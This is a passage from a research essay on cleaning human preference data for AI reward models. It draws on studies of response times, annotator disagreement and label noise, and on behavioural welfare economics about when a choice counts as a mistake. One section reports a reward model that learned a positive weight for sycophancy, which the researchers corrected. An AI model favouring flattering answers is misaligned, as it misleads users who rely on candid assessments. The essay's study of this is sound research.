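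Their experiments agree with the theory but used no human response times. One test used prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated images. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. The new method had lower error than training on choices alone, which shows that it works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

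*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used real response times. Its method assumes only that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same annotator's slower ones. It sorts each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to score the answers further apart in the faster comparisons. In tests with simulated times, it matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data.

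They then applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers, with four judgments of each pair. Real response times performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and give reasons, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice.

Two other signs of strength did better than time when the researchers used them instead. Agreement among the four annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test for reward models, by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Annotators' own ratings of each preference as clear or slight raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement is more expensive to collect than time because the developer must pay several people to judge each pair.

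Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) report more favourable results in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, where response times substantially improved predictions for new people in both synthetic data and real human decisions. They also argue that a model cannot adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences from binary choices alone. But their proof covers a simple one-layer model, and under the same assumptions ordinary logistic regression could recover a new person's preferences from enough varied choices. The result is therefore better evidence that response times help this kind of model than that choices lack the necessary information.

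### Why a fast answer is hard to interpret

In the drift-diffusion model, a fast choice can come from a strong preference or from a low threshold, which means deciding on little evidence. A person with a threshold of 0.5 and a gap of only 0.2 between the options takes 0.25 on average, the same as a person with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 4. The first picks the better option 55% of the time, and the second almost always does. Repeated choices would soon distinguish them, but a typical dataset contains one choice per person and pair. A method that assumes everyone has the same threshold would mistake the first person's near-indifference for a very strong preference.

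A slow answer is equally ambiguous. With a gap of 0.2 and a threshold of 2, the mean time rises to 3.8, and the person picks the better option 69% of the time instead of 60%. Here slowness is a sign of care, but it may also mean that the options are nearly equal or that the text is long. The same doubt applies to the slower lawyers in JudgmentBench, who did slightly better.

Passive choices are also a problem if the method treats speed as a sign of strong preference. An annotator who always clicks on the first answer is fast because they aren't comparing anything. The method will infer larger gaps from their choices, although a developer worried about passivity would want those choices to have less influence. Comparing an annotator's times only with their own other times doesn't help much if they switch between attentive and careless work during a session.

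To interpret response times, developers need more than a single total. Timing reading, choosing and explaining separately would have removed much of the confusion in MultiPref. Fast choices that follow the order of the answers are probably passive. Fast choices that stay the same when the order changes or the question is repeated are more likely to reflect a strong preference, though they could also reflect a fixed habit.

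### A test that rewards the bias

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by checking how well it predicts choices they set aside before training. If those choices contain the same bias as the training data, this test favours a model that reproduces the bias over one that corrects for it.

Suppose again that people really prefer the concise answer 60% of the time in both easy and hard cases. One reward model always predicts the concise answer. Another has learned the annotators' bias, so it predicts the concise answer in easy cases and the long one in hard cases. On choices set aside from the same dataset, the unbiased model is right 54% of the time and the biased model 58%. On judgments free of the bias, the unbiased model is right 60% of the time and the biased model 52%.

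Evaluating on a different dataset helps only if its judges don't share the bias. AI judges may share it, since many also learned from human preferences. The main experiments differ a lot in this respect.

| Experiment | What made a record suspect | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Disagreement among annotators | AI judges |
| Yeh and Li | Disagreement with AI models, or low quality scores | GPT-4o and a separate reward model |
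| Kaufmann and colleagues | Slow, slight or disputed choices | Choices set aside from MultiPref, and RewardBench 2 |
| Li, Kethireddy and Das | Disagreement with the model in training | True reward in a simulation |

### Training on records that annotators dispute

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) combined filtering, reweighting and modelling in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They used MultiPref and part of HelpSteer2, another dataset with several judgments per pair. Their method assumes that each pair has a true label, which can be a tie. It alternates between estimating the true labels from the annotators' votes and estimating each annotator's error rates from those estimated labels. *RE-PO* (2025) uses a similar procedure to estimate how likely each recorded preference is to be correct.

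The method then drops every pair whose estimated label is a tie. Ties made up 29% of pairs in MultiPref, compared with 12% under a simple vote. The method weights the remaining pairs by the strength of agreement among reliable annotators. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 vote still gets 0.51.

They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, using direct preference optimization, a standard method. They then measured how often AI judges preferred its answers to those of an older model. The first column of results adjusts for the judges' tendency to favour long answers.

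| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Pairs with low stated confidence removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| New labels and ties removed, no reweighting | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Reweighting alone gave almost no improvement here, and most of the gain came from estimating new labels and removing ties. With a different base model, the full method's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although its adjusted AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

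The results suggest that removing disputed pairs reduces noise, but they are weak evidence about whether it reduces bias. Huang and colleagues infer an annotator's reliability from agreement with the estimated labels, which depend on the other annotators' choices. If most annotators favour long answers in hard cases, the estimated labels will have the same bias, and the few annotators who resist it will look unreliable. The length adjustment makes the evaluation less vulnerable to this bias, but not to others that annotators and AI judges may share.

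For HelpSteer2, the researchers didn't know which annotator had made each judgment, so they used the judgment's position in the record instead. A single reliability score for that dataset may therefore combine judgments from several people. MultiPref includes both ordinary annotators and experts, which would allow a more direct test of whether inexperience is a marker of unreliable choices. A developer could train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on an equal number of choices by the other annotators, then have independent experts compare the results.

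### Removing records or reversing them

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) is the broadest comparison of cleaning methods, covering 13 methods on four datasets. The most reliable method removed a recorded preference if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with it. The evaluation used a separate reward model to score answers from language models trained on the original and the cleaned data.

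| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed records removed | Disputed records reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the disputed records worked better than reversing their labels on all four datasets, and on three of them reversing the labels was worse than doing nothing. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the disputed records in HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had a poor prompt, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. People probably have no real preference between two replies to a greeting, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM, so there is no correct label to restore.

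A developer who removed every complex prompt could lose some of the most useful data, even if annotators judge those prompts less reliably. One method kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic and task labels, a rough measure of complexity. It clearly raised the average score on two datasets, left it about the same on a third and slightly lowered it on the fourth. One possible reason for the gains is that complex prompts are clearer and more detailed than greetings.

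The evaluation has some weaknesses. The voting models and the scoring model are different, but they may favour similar answers because developers train such models on similar data. GPT-4o also compared the answers, and Yeh and Li report that it largely agreed with human judgments on a sample of 50. However, they count ties as successes, so a model no better than the original could still succeed more than half the time. On UltraFeedback, one filter had a success rate of 68% even though it lowered the average score from 4.11 to 3.89. For the filters that required choosing what share of records to remove, Yeh and Li tried several shares and reported the best result, which probably makes those methods look slightly better than they are.

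Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many of the removed records were wrong, because nobody knows the correct labels. So a filter can improve the trained model while discarding many sound choices.

Instead of filtering or reversing poor feedback, developers can improve the example answers a model learns from. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable feedback with small language models and people under time pressure. They argue that, when feedback is unreliable, improving these answers is more useful than training the model on preferences.

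### When errors follow a pattern

In simulations, researchers know the correct labels because they choose the true goal themselves. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk and run using comparisons between short stretches of movement. They mislabelled between 10% and 40% of the comparisons, then measured how well the robots achieved the true goal.

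The main filter tested was RIME, which keeps a comparison if it fits the reward model's predictions and reverses some of those that clearly don't. This works well for random errors, which contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. But if errors follow a pattern of their own, the reward model can learn it. In the example with long and concise answers, if the model had learned the annotators' bias towards long answers, a filter like this would remove the hard cases in which someone chose the concise answer, which are the better evidence.

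In the simulations, patterned errors often did more harm than random ones, but not always. When 30% of labels were wrong, a running robot scored 473 with random errors and 182 with errors concentrated on pairs that were hard for the reward model to distinguish. A walking robot, however, scored 363 with random errors and 498 with concentrated ones. These scores are averages of only five runs, and individual runs varied a lot.

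The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter out errors. RIME missed first place in 94% of the running tests, 63% of the walking tests and 56% of the tests with a four-legged robot. They take this as a sign that explicit filtering often fails. But each of four equally good methods would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the running results are clearly bad for RIME.

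Several newer methods don't assume that errors are equally likely throughout the data. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate the chance of a reversed label separately for each comparison, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback* lets training leave out preferences that fit poorly. These more flexible methods still don't solve the problem of identifying the true preference.

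The simulations also show that some errors hardly matter. In one test, a small AI model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the comparisons wrong, almost as many as if it had guessed. Training still produced a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random (higher is better). Most of the AI model's mistakes were on images that looked nearly the same, so the reward model still learned to tell good positions from bad ones. A developer who marks comparisons as hard should therefore separate pairs whose options are almost equally good from pairs where annotators may miss a large difference because it is difficult to see. Corrections are more useful for the second kind, since mistakes about nearly equal options do little harm.

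## Who decides that a choice is unreliable

A developer who drops, down-weights or corrects a recorded choice overrules the person who made it. The usual defence is that markers of unreliability concern only how a person chose. A rule that removes ratings given in under ten seconds, for example, applies equally to votes for cautious answers and votes for blunt ones. If this defence holds, developers can clean preference data without deciding what people ought to want. Economists and philosophers have argued about this idea for longer than AI researchers have, because governments face the same problem when they steer people's choices about saving or safety.

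### Defining a mistake without knowing what people want

In 2016 Bernheim, one of the two economists behind the unambiguous choice relation, proposed a way to avoid the circularity of defining mistakes and true preferences in terms of each other. Under his definition, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to them, and chooses differently from the same options when they understand them correctly.

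In Bernheim's example, Norma has looked inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. Later she misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box. Her false memory alone doesn't make the choice a mistake, because she may also prefer pears to apples. But if she looks inside again and picks the red box, the earlier choice no longer counts as evidence of what she wants.

One condition concerns facts about the boxes and the other concerns a second choice. Neither refers to true preferences, so Bernheim can leave it to Norma to decide whether apples are better than pears. He distinguishes direct judgments, about what people want for its own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to get it, and argues that behavioural economics has given us reason to doubt only the indirect ones.

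Suppose an annotator prefers a long legal answer that gives the wrong filing deadline. The developer could ask the annotator which deadline the answer gave, then point out the error and ask for a new choice. The original choice counts as unreliable only if the annotator had missed the error and now switches. The answer's length is a sign of complexity, which is a reason to check the choice but not enough to discount it.

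Bernheim applies this standard strictly to a well-known study of sales tax. Shoppers in the study bought less when the posted prices included the tax, but that doesn't show that what they bought at pre-tax prices was a mistake. When the researchers surveyed shoppers leaving the store, most knew about the tax. Bernheim concludes that the researchers asserted that shoppers misunderstood the tax without proving it, since mentioning tax may simply make people think about giving money to the government. Similarly, if annotators choose differently after a developer improves the display, that doesn't prove their earlier choices were wrong.

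The criterion covers fewer choices than the five markers do. Complexity and inexperience are obvious causes of misunderstanding, but third-party influence would count only if it misled the person, and a default only if the person didn't realise what it did. Present bias often wouldn't count, because someone who starts a fourth episode may know exactly how tired they will be tomorrow.

Bernheim and two colleagues used the criterion in an experiment on compound interest, which asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments. In Bernheim's example, one investment promises $24 in 15 days and the other puts $10 into an account that earns 6% a day, compounded, for 15 days. Both pay about $24. Someone who values them differently is inconsistent, but this doesn't show which value is wrong. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers discount the value given to the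 second investment.

In one study, a lesson on compound interest improved people's understanding and moved their valuations in the right direction, but did not make them better off overall. People had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson, not its substance. Suppose two people both value a promise of $24 at $20 today. When the same promise is described in terms of compound interest, one values it at $14 and the other at $20. If the lesson makes both add $6, the first is now right and the second is $6 too high, so the total error is still $6. Training for annotators could fail in the same way, for example by teaching everyone to distrust long answers.

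### The critique of the inner rational agent

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that most attempts to correct people's choices assume a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. The analyst tries to work out what this agent would have chosen. But nobody has explained how the agent reasons, or shown that its preferences would be consistent.

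In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and then named a price for selling it back. Their median was $7.12. Being handed a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from these results whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

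The Allais paradox raises the same problem. Many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Standard theory treats the two decisions as equivalent because they differ only in an 89% chance that pays the same whichever option is chosen, $500,000 in the first decision and nothing in the second. The two answers therefore conflict under the theory, but it doesn't determine which one to change.

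Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no such ranking for apples and chocolate bars, or for most pairs of chatbot answers that differ in tone or values.

Sugden summarises Bernheim's reply in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. Bernheim says that his concept of error covers only matters of fact or logic, and that he doesn't require the remaining choices to be consistent. If one person gave both valuations of the mug and understood the question each time, Bernheim would conclude only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to them. Sugden agrees that this part of the method needs no inner rational agent, and admits that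 he was unfair to call it "rather unhelpful" in his book.

Sugden still objects to how Bernheim decides which choices to exclude. A final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and in Sugden's view neither is more correct. Norma's inability to convert one into the other doesn't mean she has a false belief about what she will receive. She may never have thought about the investment as a sum of money at a later date. Sugden considers it elitist to infer that she makes everyday mistakes because she doesn't know a mathematical method.

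This objection is stronger against general knowledge tests than against specific questions. If Norma calculates simple interest, she expects $19 from the account instead of $24, and she is wrong about a fact that matters to her. A developer could learn this by asking what she expects to receive. Bernheim has also suggested checking whether she would pay to learn the final sum. Similarly, a developer could ask annotators about the answer they have just judged. A general chemistry quiz is a weaker check, because an annotator who fails it may still have understood that particular answer, and one who passes may have only skimmed it.

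*On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) sides with Bernheim, arguing that the framework withstands Sugden's criticism. But both sides deny that people carry a complete list of preferences in their heads. Bernheim thinks we mostly weigh up the things we care about when asked to choose, and may weigh them differently next time. A post from LSE concludes that inconsistent choices may all be legitimate, so we should discount one only on specific grounds, such as a false belief. On this view, an annotator who changes their answer on a retest hasn't necessarily made a mistake either time.

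Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, instead criticises Bernheim for deferring to people too much. Few real choices involve direct judgments. Even people who prefer apples probably want them for their taste or health benefits, and they can be wrong about whether apples will provide those. Sunstein also thinks people's ends can make their lives worse, for instance by leading to serious illness for little in return. He therefore proposes that regulators normally defer to informed and unbiased choices, but sometimes override them. This would protect people from some mistakes that Bernheim's criterion misses, but regulators would need a view about what makes a life go well.

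### Where the designer's values enter

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that theorists should state openly which values they use to judge people's welfare. They warn that defining welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, roughly the principle that what is good for people depends on their own judgment. A developer who uses markers faces a similar problem in several places.

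Behaviour alone can't separate wishes from mistakes, so the list of markers has to come from outside the data, and someone has to choose it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a list of known biases may omit important ones. It may also omit biases that are inconvenient for whoever writes it. For example, a company could mark every choice that an advertiser influenced while treating the effects of its own interface as ordinary use.

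Thresholds can matter as much as markers. Suppose 1,000 annotators choose between a cautious answer and a blunt one. Half work on phones, and 35% of these prefer the cautious answer. The other half work on computers, and 60% of these prefer it. Within each group, quick and slow annotators prefer the cautious answer at the same rate, but phone users are more often quick.

| Rule | Phone users kept | Computer users kept | Share choosing the cautious answer |
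|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 500 | 500 | 47.5% |
| Remove choices made in under 10 seconds | 300 | 450 | 50.0% |
| Remove choices made in under 20 seconds | 100 | 350 | 54.4% |

The rule is applied without regard to what anyone chose, but the stricter threshold changes the majority from the blunt answer to the cautious one. Developers who filter harm ratings by consistency may cause a similar shift, since the less consistent raters in PluriHarms were also more permissive. A marker can therefore change whose views a system learns even when it doesn't depend on which answers people chose.

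When a person shows present bias, a developer has to decide whether to trust the choice they made in advance or the one they made in the moment. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, describes Norah, who chooses an apple a week in advance and a Snickers bar when the time comes. Many economists would count the apple as her real preference. Bernheim objects to making this a general rule, because it is equally possible that people overthink their plans and would be happier living in the moment. He suspects that the rule appeals to successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them. He makes an exception for addiction, where neurological evidence suggests that drugs distort people's expectations of reward.

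A good model of behaviour won't resolve such disputes. Suppose viewers pick the most eye-catching film among those they expect to enjoy enough. The same formula fits viewers who pick the most enjoyable film among those that are eye-catching enough, if we swap the labels on its two terms. Bernheim uses an abstract version of this example to show that researchers can agree about every choice a model predicts and still disagree about which choices are good for the person.

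Someone also has to decide how much the future counts. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, distinguishes the rate at which a person discounts the future from the rate an evaluator uses to judge that person's welfare. The evaluator also chooses how far ahead to look. Suppose a language course takes one unit of effort a day for 30 days and then gives the learner half a unit of benefit every day. The learner is 15 units worse off after 60 days and 15 units better off after 120. A developer who measures satisfaction after two months would conclude that the app should recommend something else. Zhu argues that no measurement, not even of the brain, can determine which standard of welfare to use.

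A developer who gives extra weight to experience has to decide whose experience is relevant. For an answer about living with a chronic illness, that could be doctors or patients, and the two groups may care about different things. Years in practice was also a doubtful guide among the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Even people with direct experience can give conflicting evidence. Bernheim notes that people who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, but are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. He suspects they have changed what they mean by a middling score on the happiness scale.

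### Imposing values openly

A developer can also abandon neutrality and write the values down. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 behaviours that a language model can score separately, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. Their reward model is a weighted sum of the scores. In their experiments, they used 89 of the behaviours and estimated the weights from AI models' rankings of possible answers.

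One version constrains the sign of each weight, so desirable behaviours can't receive a negative weight and undesirable ones can't receive a positive one. The data still determine how much each behaviour matters, but they can't reverse the designers' choice of which behaviours are desirable.

Suppose the data imply a weight of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for flattery. A flattering answer that scores 3 for accuracy and 4 for flattery totals 8, and a candid answer that scores 3.5 for accuracy and 0 for flattery totals 7. If the constraint reduces the weight on flattery to zero and nothing else changes, the flattering answer drops to 6, below the candid answer's 7.

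This problem arose when Gaebler and colleagues fitted the unconstrained model to rankings by Google's Gemma 3. The model gave a positive weight to sycophancy, although the constitution that guided the rankings discourages it. The researchers could correct the weight because it was visible. Increasing the penalty made the trained models much less likely to change their rating of a text depending on whether the user said they liked it. The sign-constrained version gave broadly similar results.

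Bernheim's criterion counts a vote for a flattering answer unless the voter misunderstood something, whereas a sign constraint never lets the vote count in favour of flattery, even if the voter understood everything and likes being flattered. The sign constraint is much more intrusive, but anyone can read the list of behaviours and object to it. The effect of a marker such as a ten-second threshold on people's political views would be much harder to notice.

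Gaebler and colleagues left the weights for liberal and conservative argumentation unconstrained. This seems sensible, but deciding which behaviours are political is also a value judgment, since people disagree politically about what counts as harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not settle whose values a model should reflect, and they warn that training may exploit behaviours missing from the list.

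### Asking people what they want

Another way to limit the designer's role is to let people describe their own preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people's descriptions or their past choices give an AI agent better guidance, analysing results from 267 adults in the United States.

Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote. Later they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions. Their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent had picked, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5.

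| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices did slightly better than written instructions overall. They gave better predictions for 46% of participants, while instructions did better for 28%. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal Allais-type patterns. Choices probably did better because people struggle to put their preferences into words. The AI-written instructions were on average more than six times as long as theirs, so people might close the gap with help writing.

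But predicting people's choices better doesn't show that those choices got them what they wanted. Ellis and Huang measured success by whether an agent picked what the person later picked under similar conditions. Suppose someone wants the highest average payment, but in 3 of the 13 pairs picks the option with the largest prize instead. An agent that copies this habit scores 100%, while one that always picks the highest average, as the person asked, scores 77%.

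The advantage of past choices was about six percentage points larger for people who showed Allais-type patterns at every opportunity than for people who never did. These patterns are inconsistent under standard theory, so past choices were most useful for predicting the people whose choices some economists would want to correct. Whether this favours using choices depends on whether the patterns are mistakes, which the experiment wasn't designed to test. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ.

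The choice of AI model can affect how much weight a person's instructions receive relative to their past choices. When the two agents disagreed, a third agent that received both the instructions and the past choices followed the prediction based on the instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% of the time with GPT-5.4. A developer who switches models may therefore change this weighting without intending to.

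Self-reports also depend on how people interpret the question. Bernheim imagines Norma, who says at a party that wine would make her happier but chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her answer is true but leaves out something she cares about. He recommends using such answers to help predict what people would choose if they understood the consequences, instead of treating them as direct measures of welfare.

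### Checks on the developer

Developers still have to use judgment, but some safeguards make it harder to misuse, such as fixing the markers and thresholds before looking at the choices. With five possible markers and four thresholds for each, a developer has 20 filters to choose from and could pick the one with the most convenient result. Researchers guard against this in experiments by registering their plans in advance, as Ellis and Huang did. Work on cleaning preference data has been less strict. For example, Yeh and Li reported the best of several filter settings.

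Ellis and Huang's exclusions show how hard it is to ignore content completely. They removed 23 people for pasting text into their instructions, a criterion based on how the instructions were produced. They also removed six people for uninformative instructions, which required judging what those people had written. That judgment seems uncontroversial, since two of the six had written nothing and another had written only "select A". But such judgments are more delicate when annotators give unusual reasons for a political opinion.

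Developers could also ask whether they would have flagged the record if the person had made the opposite choice. A time limit usually passes this test, because it would flag either choice. A filter that removes choices when reward models disagree with them fails, because it would have kept the opposite choice. A marker that fails may still be worth using. For example, letting autoplay run is weaker evidence of a preference than stopping it, because only stopping takes effort. But developers who treat the two choices differently should be able to give a reason like this one. This proposed test needs no new data, so outsiders could apply it to any published filter.

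The phone example shows that passing the test isn't enough, so developers should also compare the people and opinions they remove with those they keep. The 20-second rule removes 550 choices, of which 42% favour the cautious answer, compared with 54% of those that remain. Among phone users, the share is 35% both before and after filtering. If the quick phone users had been clicking at random, about half would have picked the cautious answer, so the rule has probably removed sound choices. Giving phone users their original weight brings the overall share back to 47.5%. This works only if the developer has recorded who used a phone, and someone still has to decide which groups to check. Ghafouri and colleagues tried part of this safeguard when they compared the harm ratings of more and less consistent annotators.

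Reporting the results for every threshold, as in the table above, lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on a particular threshold. Bernheim similarly recommends repeating a welfare analysis under different views of which choices count. If the cautious answer wins under every reasonable threshold, the developer's choice of threshold hardly matters. If it wins only with thresholds above 10 seconds, the data don't settle the question.

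Asking people again under better conditions is the most direct way to apply Bernheim's criterion. He imagines a man who saves nothing when left alone and 10% of his income after seeing advertisements showing happy retirees. After a session with a neutral adviser who explains the consequences but recommends nothing, the man chooses 8%, and prefers 10% to zero if those are the only options. We could then conclude, without relying on our own view of how much he should save, that the advertisements improved his decision. The compound interest experiment used the same idea, and in *RLHS*, people also had more information when they judged purchases a second time.

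The designer's values can still affect which conditions count as better. An adviser who explains the benefits of saving at length and mentions the costs only briefly isn't neutral. Sometimes a developer can avoid giving any advice by removing the source of confusion. Bernheim considers gamblers who expect tails after several heads. If an experimenter secretly renames the two sides of the coin before each toss, the gamblers can't tell which side is due, so their bets no longer reflect this belief. For chatbot answers, a developer could similarly hide the model's name or rewrite both answers to the same length, though rewriting may change more than the length.

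Finally, people could say which of their own choices to trust, though Ellis and Huang's results give some reason for caution. They asked participants whether an agent should use their past choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one worked better than the other, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing. However, this required participants to predict how two AI agents would perform. Someone may be bad at that and still recognize an unreliable choice of their own, such as clicking on a video by accident.

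A better test would show people the cases where their instructions and past choices imply different decisions, and ask which decision they endorse. This would take little time, because the two agents disagreed on only 25% of the new choices, or about three per person. The answers would still depend on when and how the question was asked, but they would show what people think when they see the conflict.

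### Acting only where several measures agree

Beshears and colleagues want their six approaches to normative preferences used together. This suggests that a developer should correct a choice, or advise someone against it, only when several measures agree. The choice made by the annotator who overlooked the wrong deadline could meet this standard if the annotator failed a question about the answer, switched after seeing the error, and said that accuracy was what mattered. Norah's choice of snack would not, because she planned to eat the apple and later chose the chocolate, so the developer would leave her preference undecided.

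Requiring several measures to agree before acting on a choice protects sound choices but leaves more mistakes in place. Suppose 200 of 1,000 choices are mistakes, and each measure detects 80% of mistakes but also flags 10% of sound choices. One measure alone would flag 160 mistakes and 80 sound choices. Three measures that err independently would all agree on about 102 mistakes and one sound choice. Someone still has to decide whether sparing 79 sound choices is worth leaving 58 more mistakes uncorrected. Measures that share an assumption, such as two questionnaires by the same designer, would offer less protection.
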